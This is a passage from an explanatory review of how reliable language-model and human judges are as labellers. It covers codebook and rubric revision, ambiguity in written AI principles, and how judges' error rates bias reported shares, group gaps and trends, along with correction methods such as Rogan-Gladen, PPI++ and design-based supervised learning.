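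### A revised codebook for Cold War documents

The largest improvement came from an experiment with people. Nakamura and colleagues chose a predicate on which their three coders had agreed poorly: whether advice to American presidents during Cold War crises focused on an adversary's politics rather than on military matters. One of them revised the codebook, and the same three people and 13 models then relabelled the same 100 texts.

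With the longer instructions, alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. If the share of yeses stayed roughly the same, agreement between two coders would have risen from 64% of the texts to about 82%, and agreement among all three from about 46% to nearly three quarters. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human coders, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse than before. The instructions may have been too complex for these small models.

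The coders had seen the texts before, and one of them had written the new codebook, so practice could explain some of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned each crowd worker to a single codebook, and those who used the revised version also did better.

It is less clear which part of the revision helped. The paper attributes the improvement to clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But the two codebooks in its appendix have almost identical definitions and rules, and differ mainly in four example passages that the new one adds. Either the examples accounted for most of the improvement, or the appendix doesn't show the codebook that the coders first used.

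The coders probably also moved closer to what the original study had meant. Under the old codebook, they disagreed with the study's published labels somewhat less often than they disagreed with each other, which was 36% of the time. The rate was at least 18%, because the three coders split on 54 texts, and at least one of them must have contradicted the published label on each. Under the new codebook, they disagreed with the published labels about as often as with each other, which would be about 18% of the time. The examples may have helped, since they came from the original article and showed something of what its author meant.

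### Explaining what a searcher wants

Researchers who test search engines need judges to decide whether a document is relevant to a query. A short query such as "jaguar speed" doesn't show whether the searcher wants the animal or the car. Human judges in TREC, a long-running series of search-engine tests, have therefore traditionally also received a description of what the searcher wants and a paragraph on which documents count as relevant, but model judges often receive only the query.

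In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote the missing statements for TREC queries from 2019 and 2020. Four models then judged documents with and without those statements.

| | Agreement, 2019 | Agreement, 2020 | Judged relevant, 2019 | Judged relevant, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the query only | 0.39 | 0.43 | 71% | 63% |
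| Models with the full statement | 0.43 | 0.49 | 60% | 51% |
| People | – | – | 44% | 32% |

The statements modestly raised agreement among the four models, measured by Fleiss' kappa. They also brought the share of documents the models judged relevant closer to the human share, although the models remained much more lenient than people.

Agreement with people improved for both 2019 and 2020 only when the statement contained information that wasn't in the query. Given only the query, the model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human judges at a kappa of 0.41 for 2019 and 0.39 for 2020. With a statement that a model wrote from the query alone, kappa was 0.37 and 0.40. When the model writing the statement also saw one document that people had judged relevant and one that they hadn't, kappa was 0.46 and 0.45.

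An older TREC collection included human-written statements of what the searcher wanted. Given these, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human judges at a kappa of 0.56. The kappa was 0.31 with statements that a model had written from the query alone, and 0.44 with the best ones written using example documents. A longer statement can be wrong about what the searcher wants, and a judge who follows it carefully will then make more mistakes.

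### Rewriting rules until models agree

Judges also disagree about how to apply written principles for AI systems, as they do with short queries. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models did not all give the same answer in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they differed in more than 85%.

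They measured ambiguity as entropy. If a share $p$ of interpreters say that a response complies, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This score is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly, much like DELTA for written rules. If one of 12 interpreters disagrees with the rest, this score is 0.41.

He and colleagues first tried to reduce the entropy by telling all five models how to interpret a rule. They wrote 12 strategies based on the principles that courts use to interpret laws, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules that had divided the models most, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models received no strategy. The benefit varied by rule, and for some rules only a few strategies lowered the entropy.

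Telling every model to read a rule narrowly can increase agreement, and so can telling every model to read it broadly. The two instructions sometimes lead to opposite verdicts on the same response, so the increase in agreement can't show which reading is right.

The second method was to rewrite the rules. A small model proposed revisions, and He and colleagues selected those that lowered entropy on difficult conversations. They tested the final versions on 5,000 other conversations. Here a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, served as all 12 interpreters by using each of the 12 strategies in turn.

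| Original: the response must... | Entropy | Revised: the response must... | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain content that violates these freedoms | 0.051 |
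| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

The reductions are large, but almost every response will pass the revised rule, since most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture. A soup recipe, for example, doesn't oppose torture, so a strict interpreter could say that it breaks the first rule, while a lenient one could say that the rule is irrelevant. The revised rule removes this dispute because a recipe clearly doesn't promote torture.

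The revised rule is an improvement if the rulemakers only wanted to forbid support for torture. If they wanted the chatbot to object when a user praises torture, the revised rule is too weak, because a chatbot that changes the subject might pass. He and colleagues acknowledge that the revision changes what the rule requires, although their discussion reverses the two versions. They kept only revisions that most of seven human reviewers thought hadn't substantially changed the meaning. They also warn that consistent judgments may not match what the rulemakers intended.

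### How agreement can rise while validity falls

An invented example shows how judges' agreement can differ from their accuracy. Of 100 company statements, 30 clearly acknowledge a risk, 50 clearly don't, and 20 are borderline. Suppose 15 of the borderline statements acknowledge a risk in the sense the researcher means, so the correct total is 45. Judges recognise the same 20 statements as borderline but have no rule for them, so each judge says yes to a random half. The researcher then adds a default answer for borderline statements.

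| | No default | "If unsure, answer no" | "If unsure, answer yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two judges | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statements counted as yes | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Correct labels | 90 | 85 | 95 |

Both defaults produce perfect agreement, but one makes the labels less accurate and the other more accurate. A researcher who looked only at alpha couldn't tell them apart. Nakamura and colleagues give the same warning about coding every unclear text as zero.

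A default can still make sense when one mistake is worse than the other. For instance, a hospital might tell reviewers to flag any message that could describe an emergency. That instruction changes the predicate from "describes an emergency" to "could describe an emergency", and the hospital should report the new predicate.

### Clarifying rubrics without human labels

If disagreement between model judges reveals unclear criteria, researchers might be able to find and fix those criteria without paying people for new labels. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026. They split each rubric into smaller criteria and had five models from three companies apply them to a set of development texts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, using the disputed texts and the judges' explanations, without any human labels.

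The five judges then applied the old and new rubrics to other texts from three datasets that already had human ratings. The table shows the changes, with 95% intervals.

| Dataset | Change in alpha among the models | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
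| USR (chatbot conversations) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the increase in alpha on SummEval met the standard that Han and Kim set in advance, a rise of at least 0.05 with an interval that excludes zero. After correction for nine comparisons, neither the rise in alpha on USR nor the fall in human agreement on HealthBench was statistically significant.

The same model also rewrote an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random from those that the procedure hadn't selected. On SummEval, this left alpha almost unchanged (0.572, compared with 0.577 for the original rubric), while rewriting the most disputed criteria raised it to 0.646. Added examples can't explain the difference, because 16 of the 23 randomly chosen criteria received them, compared with 12 of the 23 most disputed. The judges had evidently been reading the most disputed criteria differently.

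However, on all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly less with people after Claude rewrote the disputed criteria than after it rewrote the random ones. Each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Han and Kim suggest that when a criterion has several readings, an editor without human labels may choose one that the human annotators didn't have in mind. The judges would then all adopt that reading, so they would agree more with each other but no more with people.

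That explanation is plausible, but the SummEval result is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Han and Kim compared the human ratings with the average score of all five judges, and averaging already removes much of the disagreement between them. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of $n$ judges whose scores have an average correlation of $r$:

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If we use alpha to approximate $r$, the reliability of five judges' average score rises from 0.87 to 0.90. If the new rubric had only removed noise, without changing the judges' shared interpretation, their correlation with the experts should have risen from 0.501 to about 0.509. The experiment was too small to detect such a gain, so it can't show that the judges adopted a wrong reading. It does show that a noticeable rise in agreement can be of little use to someone who already averages several judges.

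The HealthBench test was also limited. The procedure rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the test items. An increase of 0.07 on those items would have raised the overall alpha by about 0.01. Disagreement among the physicians also left less room for improvement.

Clearer wording can sometimes fix a plain error. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a response contains no requests for more information from the user. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response that consisted entirely of such requests. Its explanation was correct that the response failed, but it recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna recorded the same wrong verdict without an explanation. The judges agreed, but a clearer instruction about how to record the answer might have corrected both without changing the criterion's meaning.

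### Criteria that point to different winners

A rubric can have precise criteria but no rule for combining them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks how to get to campus. The first answer names two travel options and mentions the cost. The second recommends one option and uses no more than 12 words. Each answer meets two of the rubric's four criteria.

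If the first answer's two criteria have 35% of the weight each and the other two have 15% each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, the second answer wins by the same margin. This is similar to the problem with the two emails that were formal in different ways, except that here the rubric doesn't determine a winner even if judges agree on every criterion.

Pan and colleagues told six open models which of two answers had won on each of five criteria. They instructed the models to name an overall winner only if that answer was at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer won on at least one criterion, the models had to call the result undetermined. The instructions explicitly banned weighting the criteria or taking a majority vote.

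The models made no mistakes when the criteria didn't conflict. But on 1,345 pairs of answers where the criteria did conflict, the models named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had always won on more criteria. Several judges could therefore agree on a winner by counting criteria, which the instructions had banned.

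These models answered without step-by-step reasoning. When Pan and colleagues turned reasoning on for three models, they found only two violations in 9,720 judgments. Capable models can therefore follow a conflict rule when given one.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model that also used reasoning, still chose winners when the prompt had no rule for conflicting criteria. It read pairs of answers and judged the criteria itself. On 400 presentations with conflicting criteria, it named a winner 176 times without the explicit rule and never with it. In 119 of those 176 cases, it didn't state the assumption that had decided the result. The output format also changed between the two prompts, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

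Naming a winner can be reasonable, since someone who asks which answer is better usually wants a choice. But a reader of a table of results can't tell whether the weight given to brevity came from the rubric or the model. Stating the weight in the rubric shows where it came from, though the weight may still be wrong.

Pan and colleagues tested one such rule on a dataset of human judgments with four criteria. When an answer could win only if no criterion favored the other answer, 78.0% of comparisons were decided. Also letting an answer win if it was better on three criteria and worse on one raised this to 80.5%. Among comparisons that people had not called a tie, the extra verdicts contradicted people's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the other verdicts. The 3.9% rate is still low, so the additional rule seems reasonable for that dataset.

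Even a perfectly applied rule can give a verdict that the person it is meant for rejects. In another dataset, people compared chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to each person's own ratings of the three qualities. The result contradicted that person's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average ratings of three other people instead, it contradicted the choice 28.8% of the time.

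The rule was the same in both cases, so the increase came from differences in how people had rated the three qualities. The 0.6% may be too low, because people may adjust their ratings to fit an answer they already prefer. Still, the comparison shows that a precise rule for combining criteria doesn't remove disagreement about the criteria themselves.

### Using disagreement to choose texts for review

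Disagreement between models can help researchers decide which texts people should read. Nakamura and colleagues suggest starting with a small random sample that people label by hand, then revising the codebook where the labelers disagree. Several models then apply the revised codebook to more texts, and people review the texts on which the models disagree. The researchers repeat this until clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements.

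The specialists who checked some of the political texts disagreed nearly six times as often on the texts where the models agreed least as on those where the models agreed most. Reviewers could therefore read much less if they chose texts by how much the models disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether six simple features of the texts, including length, rare words and hedging, could predict disagreement instead, and found little evidence that they did.

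People then have to decide what to do about each dispute. If the codebook doesn't cover the case, they can add a rule that fits the study's purpose. If the text is a real borderline case, they may do better to label it "unclear" than to invent a rule. Han and Kim likewise recommend using model disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what the criteria should mean.

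Reviewers who read only the texts on which the models disagree would miss mistakes that all the models share. On the texts where the models agreed most, they matched each other 99% of the time but matched the specialists only 90% of the time. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

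## What judges' errors do to a reported result

Even with a good codebook and a careful review, some labels will be wrong. Readers of a study usually see only a summary of the labels, such as a share, a difference between two groups or a trend. The same number of wrong labels can leave one of these summaries accurate and make another badly wrong.

### How wrong labels change a share

Two rates describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is how often the judge labels a text yes when it satisfies the predicate, and specificity is how often the judge labels a text no when it doesn't. Both rates assume that every text has a correct label.

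Some of the judge's yeses are correct and the rest are false alarms. If the true share is $\theta$, the sensitivity $q_1$ and the specificity $q_0$, the share that the judge reports is on average

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 reads 1,000 company statements from each of two industries.

| | First industry | Second industry |
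|---|---|---|
| Statements that mention risk | 200 | 100 |
| Correct yeses | 160 | 80 |
| False yeses | 40 | 45 |
| True share | 20% | 10% |
| Reported share | 20% | 12.5% |

The first industry's share is exactly right, although the judge missed 40 statements and wrongly accepted 40 others. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that every imperfect judge has one true share at which the two kinds of error cancel:

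$$\frac{1-q_0}{(1-q_0)+(1-q_1)}$$

This judge's errors cancel when 20% of statements mention risk. It reports too many yeses below that rate and too few above it. The relative error is largest for rare predicates. If only 1% of statements mentioned risk, this judge would report 5.75%.

### Errors that differ between groups

In the example, the true gap between the industries is 10 points and the reported gap is 7.5. Rearranging the formula for $p$ explains why:

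$$p = (q_1+q_0-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0)$$

The last term is the same for both industries, so it disappears when one share is subtracted from the other. The measured gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by $q_1+q_0-1$, called Youden's index, which is 0.75 here. The slope of a straight-line trend shrinks by the same factor. As long as the judge is better than chance and equally accurate in both groups, on average errors make a difference look smaller but don't reverse it.

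Now suppose the second industry's statements contain more legal boilerplate, which the judge often mistakes for a mention of risk, so its specificity there is only 0.90. That industry's reported share rises to 17%, and the gap falls to 3 points. At a specificity of 0.85, the share would be 21.5%, and the second industry's statements would seem to mention risk more often than the first's.

An agreement score calculated over all the texts doesn't show this. In the table below, three judges each find 240 of the 300 statements that mention risk, 160 in the first industry and 80 in the second. Each also wrongly accepts 130 statements that don't mention risk, so all three have the same kappa with the correct labels. They differ only in how those 130 errors are divided between the two industries.

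| False yeses, first and second industry | Reported shares | Gap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 90 | 20.0% and 17.0% | 3.0 points | 0.66 |
| 61 and 69 | 22.1% and 14.9% | 7.2 points | 0.66 |
| 90 and 40 | 25.0% and 12.0% | 13.0 points | 0.66 |

Researchers therefore need to check the judge separately in each group they compare. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads patient records for signs of a side effect. A study of a drug's safety would need the model to err equally often for patients who took the drug and patients who didn't.

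### A model that treats "you" as toxic

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a case where such errors reversed a trend. They compared Claude Haiku 5.5's labels with crowd workers' on 1.25 million news-site comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without a second-person word such as "you" or "your", and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

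This matters because people address each other more often as a discussion goes on. A second-person word appeared in 23% of non-toxic comments that started a thread and in 61% of those at least six replies down. Haiku's false alarms therefore became more common deeper in the thread. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's.

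To test whether the pronouns caused the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's, Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments. This removed two thirds of the gap. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the gap larger.

Some of Haiku's false alarms may have been rude comments that the crowd missed. No crowd worker called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but it is surely ruder than the same remark about somebody else, so changing the pronoun may have made some comments less toxic. But Haiku also flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", and its false alarms rose with the number of second-person words even among comments that no crowd worker had objected to.

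Choosing the model with the best agreement wouldn't have solved the problem. Yue and Vance also compared models after adjusting each one to flag about as many comments as the crowd did. Haiku then agreed with the crowd more than Gemma 3 27B did (a kappa of 0.31 versus 0.26), but toxicity still rose with depth under Haiku's labels, while under Gemma's it fell at nearly the same rate as under the crowd's.

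They also prove that a judge with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. That range allows for the worst possible placement of the errors, and real judges did better. Across several results on six collections of text, no judge with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a result. On the news comments, however, the judges that reached 0.6 had been trained partly on labels from the same crowd.

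### Correcting a share for known error rates

If a researcher knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the reported share can be solved for the true one:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the second industry in the first example, it turns the reported 12.5% into $(0.125-0.05)/0.75 = 10\%$, the true figure.

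Researchers estimate the two rates from texts that people have also labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 human-labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs drawn from different reviewers' reports were similar. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 others. The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, acknowledging that this assumes the rates are constant. Even if they are, three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%, a range that makes a large difference to the corrected result if similar pairs are rare.

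The formula can fail badly when error rates differ between groups. If specificity is 0.95 in the first industry and 0.90 in the second, but the researcher uses 0.95 for both, the corrected shares are 20% and 16%, a gap of 4 points instead of the true 10. If specificity in the second industry is 0.85, the correction enlarges that industry's false lead from 1.5 points to 2. Dividing by Youden's index restores a gap that has shrunk, but it also enlarges any part of the gap that the judge's errors created. This is also why it increased Haiku's false rise from 0.93 points per level to 2.02.

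*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even larger error when Mistral Large judged whether two models had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
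| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The first two methods gave the wrong model as better, with high confidence. Using separate error rates avoided that mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the formula divides by Youden's index, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers. PPI++, which doesn't divide by this index, correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

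Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each group, and the difference between the two, before relying on a correction. In biology, both would have been a clear warning. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the difference in the index was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points. Passing this check is therefore weaker evidence than failing it, especially when the groups are close in accuracy.

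### Using a random sample of human labels

PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference, a method that estimates how far the judge's total is off without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the texts, and the judge labels both the sample and the rest. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p - p_s)$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the share of yeses among the human labels, $p_s$ is the judge's share on the same sample, and $p$ is the judge's share on the full collection. In the basic method, $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose the judge reports 17% for the second industry. In a random sample of 200 statements, people say yes to 20 and the judge says yes to 35. The estimate is $10\% + (17\% - 17.5\%) = 9.5\%$.

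PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, so a poor judge doesn't cause the extreme results that the Rogan-Gladen formula can produce.

The table shows how much each method helps in the first industry, where the true share is 20%, sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95. It assumes 200 random human labels and an unlimited number of texts labelled by the judge.

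| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | ±3.9 points |
| PPI++, best $\lambda$ | ±3.7 points |

With PPI++, 200 human labels are as informative as about 460 would be alone. Even if the judge labels millions more texts, the margin of error won't shrink further unless people label more too. Rogan-Gladen hardly improves on the human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to make the Rogan-Gladen estimate more precise than human labels alone.

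One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen formula is that it still works if the labelled texts contain a different share of yeses from the full collection, provided sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the researcher deliberately chose a sample in which half the statements mention risk, the judge would report 42.5%, which is 7.5 points too low. The basic form of prediction-powered inference would add those 7.5 points to the first industry's 20%, which was already correct, giving 27.5%.

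Design-based supervised learning solves this problem if the researcher knows each text's probability of entering the human sample. It replaces the judge's label $\hat{Y}_i$ with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-\hat{Y}_i)$$

where $Y_i$ is the human label, $\pi_i$ is the probability that a person labels text $i$, and $S_i$ is 1 if a person does and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge misses a statement that mentions risk and there is a 10% chance that a person labels it. If nobody does, its value stays 0. If somebody does, the value is $0 + 10 \times (1-0) = 10$. The average is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which is the correct label.

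The researcher then uses these values in the regression instead of the judge's labels. Because each text's value is correct on average, the method removes the bias even if the judge is worse in one group than in another. Every text must have some chance of human review, so a researcher who sends only the difficult cases to people can't use this method. Yue and Vance developed a related method that usually chooses the comments with the most influence on the result. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

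All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the people share the judge's mistake, the correction leaves it in place.

### When some texts have no single right label

A borderline text may have no correct label for a correction to recover. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper end counts every one as a yes. If 1,000 texts include 200 clear yeses and 120 ambiguous texts, the share is between 20% and 32%. In symbols, with $A_i = 1$ for an ambiguous text and 0 for a clear one,

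$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[(1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i + A_i\big]$$

Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't narrow as the collection grows, because more texts also bring more ambiguous ones.

Ranges can become too wide to show a difference. Suppose the first collection's share is between 20% and 32%, and a second collection of 1,000 texts has 100 clear yeses and 120 ambiguous texts, so its share is between 10% and 22%. The first collection's lead could then be anything from −2 to 22 points. But the extremes require a reader to say yes to every ambiguous text in one collection and no to every one in the other. A reader who gives the same answer to all of them would find a lead of 10 points, either 32% to 22% or 20% to 10%. The full range is still safer to report, because the texts in the two collections may be ambiguous for different reasons,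 and a single rule could count them as yes in one collection and no in the other.

To decide which texts are ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people review a random sample and using disagreement between several models as a first guess for the rest. The researcher then corrects the guesses with the same kind of weighting as in design-based supervised learning. Nakamura and colleagues advise calling a text ambiguous when in doubt, because wrongly excluding an ambiguous text could make the range too narrow, whereas wrongly including a clear one only makes it wider.

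The simple version of the range assumes that every clear text is labeled correctly. If the judge mislabeled 5% of the 880 clear texts in the first collection, always in the same direction, the true share could lie 4.4 points outside the range. Nakamura and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix.

### How often the choice of model changes a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to different conclusions than human labels do. They used 37 labelling tasks from social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts per task.

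A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels gave a statistically significant difference where the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or gave one in the opposite direction.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference when human labels didn't | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reversed a difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |
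| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to the hypotheses where human labels showed a difference and those where they didn't. By this measure, the smallest Llama model's labels were hardly better than random ones. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models.

Baumann and colleagues call such wrong conclusions "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intends them. A dishonest researcher could try several models and prompts and report only the convenient result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%.

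These figures are high partly because there were so many attempts. A fair test has a 5% chance of giving a false positive, so 90 independent tests of this kind would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The 90 or more combinations weren't independent, since they all used the same texts, but the 94.4% still mainly reflects how easy it is to find a false result by trying many combinations. The 31% is a better guide to the risk for an honest researcher who uses one good model.

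That figure counts a significant result and a non-significant one as opposite conclusions, although the estimates behind them may be nearly identical. Errors were most common when the result from the human labels was close to the 5% cut-off, where a second team of human coders might also have reached a different conclusion. Baumann and colleagues didn't measure how often that would happen. The models they used date from 2025 or earlier.

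They report that tasks with higher human agreement were no safer, which would be surprising if models struggle with the same texts as people. But they had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so most tasks with a known Krippendorff's alpha had an alpha of 1. The test could hardly have found a relationship with so little variation in agreement left. Removing those texts should also have made the labelling easier, so the risk in ordinary data could be higher.

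Prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation that the analysis could account for. The analysis only compared prompts with and without examples, and short prompts with detailed ones. It had no separate term for paraphrases, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence on rewording.

Yue and Vance tested a newer model, Haiku, on news comments and compared it with human judges. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments and asked whether toxicity rose, fell or stayed the same as threads got deeper. Haiku's labels led to a different answer from the crowd's in 70% to 100% of samples. A single crowd worker's labels led to a different answer from the other workers' majority in 15% to 37%. Human labels therefore also changed some conclusions, but far fewer than Haiku's did.

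Another result in the same data held whichever judge was used. According to the crowd, toxic comments were more than twice as likely as others to receive toxic replies. Haiku, a single crowd worker and the conventional classifiers with the best agreement all found in every sample that toxic comments were more likely to receive toxic replies, though they often misjudged the size of the effect. The trend with depth was much weaker, so errors could easily overwhelm it.

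Human labels reduced the risk of false findings in Baumann and colleagues' experiments. With 100 human labels and no model, only about 10% of the hypotheses with no real difference produced a false one. Adding uncorrected model labels raised this to between 30% and 38%. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning brought it back down but increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because the uncorrected analysis treats thousands of uncertain labels as certain and so finds differences too easily, including real ones.

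### Searching for a description that separates two collections

Trying many predicates carries a similar risk to trying many models. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the 2022 system for describing how two collections of text differ, so that users can also say what they want to learn. A user might give it patients' reports about two drugs and ask how the side effects differ. GPT-3 reads samples and proposes 60 descriptions, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia", and a smaller model, Flan-T5, judges whether the texts satisfy each one. The system keeps a description only if the difference between the collections has a p-value of 0.001 or less, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

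With this strict threshold, the system rarely keeps a description because of chance in which texts were chosen. If none of the 60 descriptions marked a real difference between the collections, and the judge erred equally in both, the system would wrongly keep an average of about 0.06 descriptions.

The threshold doesn't control errors that differ between the collections. Suppose 10% of the reports about each drug mention paranoia, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Patients taking the first drug joke more often about being "paranoid" that they'll miss a dose, so the judge's specificity is 0.93 for that drug and 0.95 for the other. The judge would then mark 14.3% of reports about the first drug and 12.5% of reports about the second as mentioning paranoia. The collections in this project average about 17,000 texts, and the system searches half of each. With 8,500 texts per drug,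 the 1.8-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.0003, and the system would report a difference that doesn't exist.

Choosing the best candidate makes this more likely, because a description can rank first because of a real difference, an error in its favor, or both. Suppose the true gaps for 60 descriptions and the judge's errors both follow bell curves centered on zero, with standard deviations of 3 points for the gaps and 2 points for the errors. The largest reported gap will average about 8.4 points, of which about 5.8 are real. For a description chosen at random, the errors would average zero.

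Running the same judge on new texts wouldn't reveal the problem, because patients in the new reports would make the same jokes and the judge would misread them again. Zhong and colleagues keep half of each collection out of the search and have people check the system's discoveries on a random sample from that half. Three crowd workers rate how certain they are that each text satisfies the description. In the example with 60 descriptions, judges without the model's errors would on average find a gap of about 5.8 points for the winning description, instead of 8.4.

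## When a description is reliable enough for an evaluation or an audit

A judge can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. In the earlier example about company statements, the judge reported exactly the right share for the first industry because its errors cancelled out. But 40 of the 200 statements it marked yes didn't mention risk, so anyone who used its labels to find statements that mention risk would be wrong one time in five.

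### What each use requires

| Use | Most damaging failure | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | The judge is stricter with some systems than with others | Human labels for each system, and a second judge from another developer |
| Estimating a share | False yeses and missed yeses don't cancel out | Human labels on a random sample |
| Tracking change | The judge's errors change over time | A fixed set of texts judged again each time, and new human labels from each period |
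| Deciding a single case | The label on that text is wrong or arbitrary | Repeated judgments of that text, then human review |

A strict judge can still rank systems correctly if it is equally strict with all of them. But suppose two chatbots each comply with a rule in 80% of their answers. The judge never passes a bad answer, but it fails 2% of the first chatbot's good answers and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second uses an unusual format. The chatbots would score 78% and 72%, although the judge labelled 95% of all answers correctly.

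Close scores can make rankings unstable even without such favouritism. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 model judges, 11 moved by four or more places between benchmarks. On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges' kappas differed by less than 0.01 on average, while the sampling error of a single kappa was roughly ±0.03, so some of the movement was probably near-equal judges changing places.

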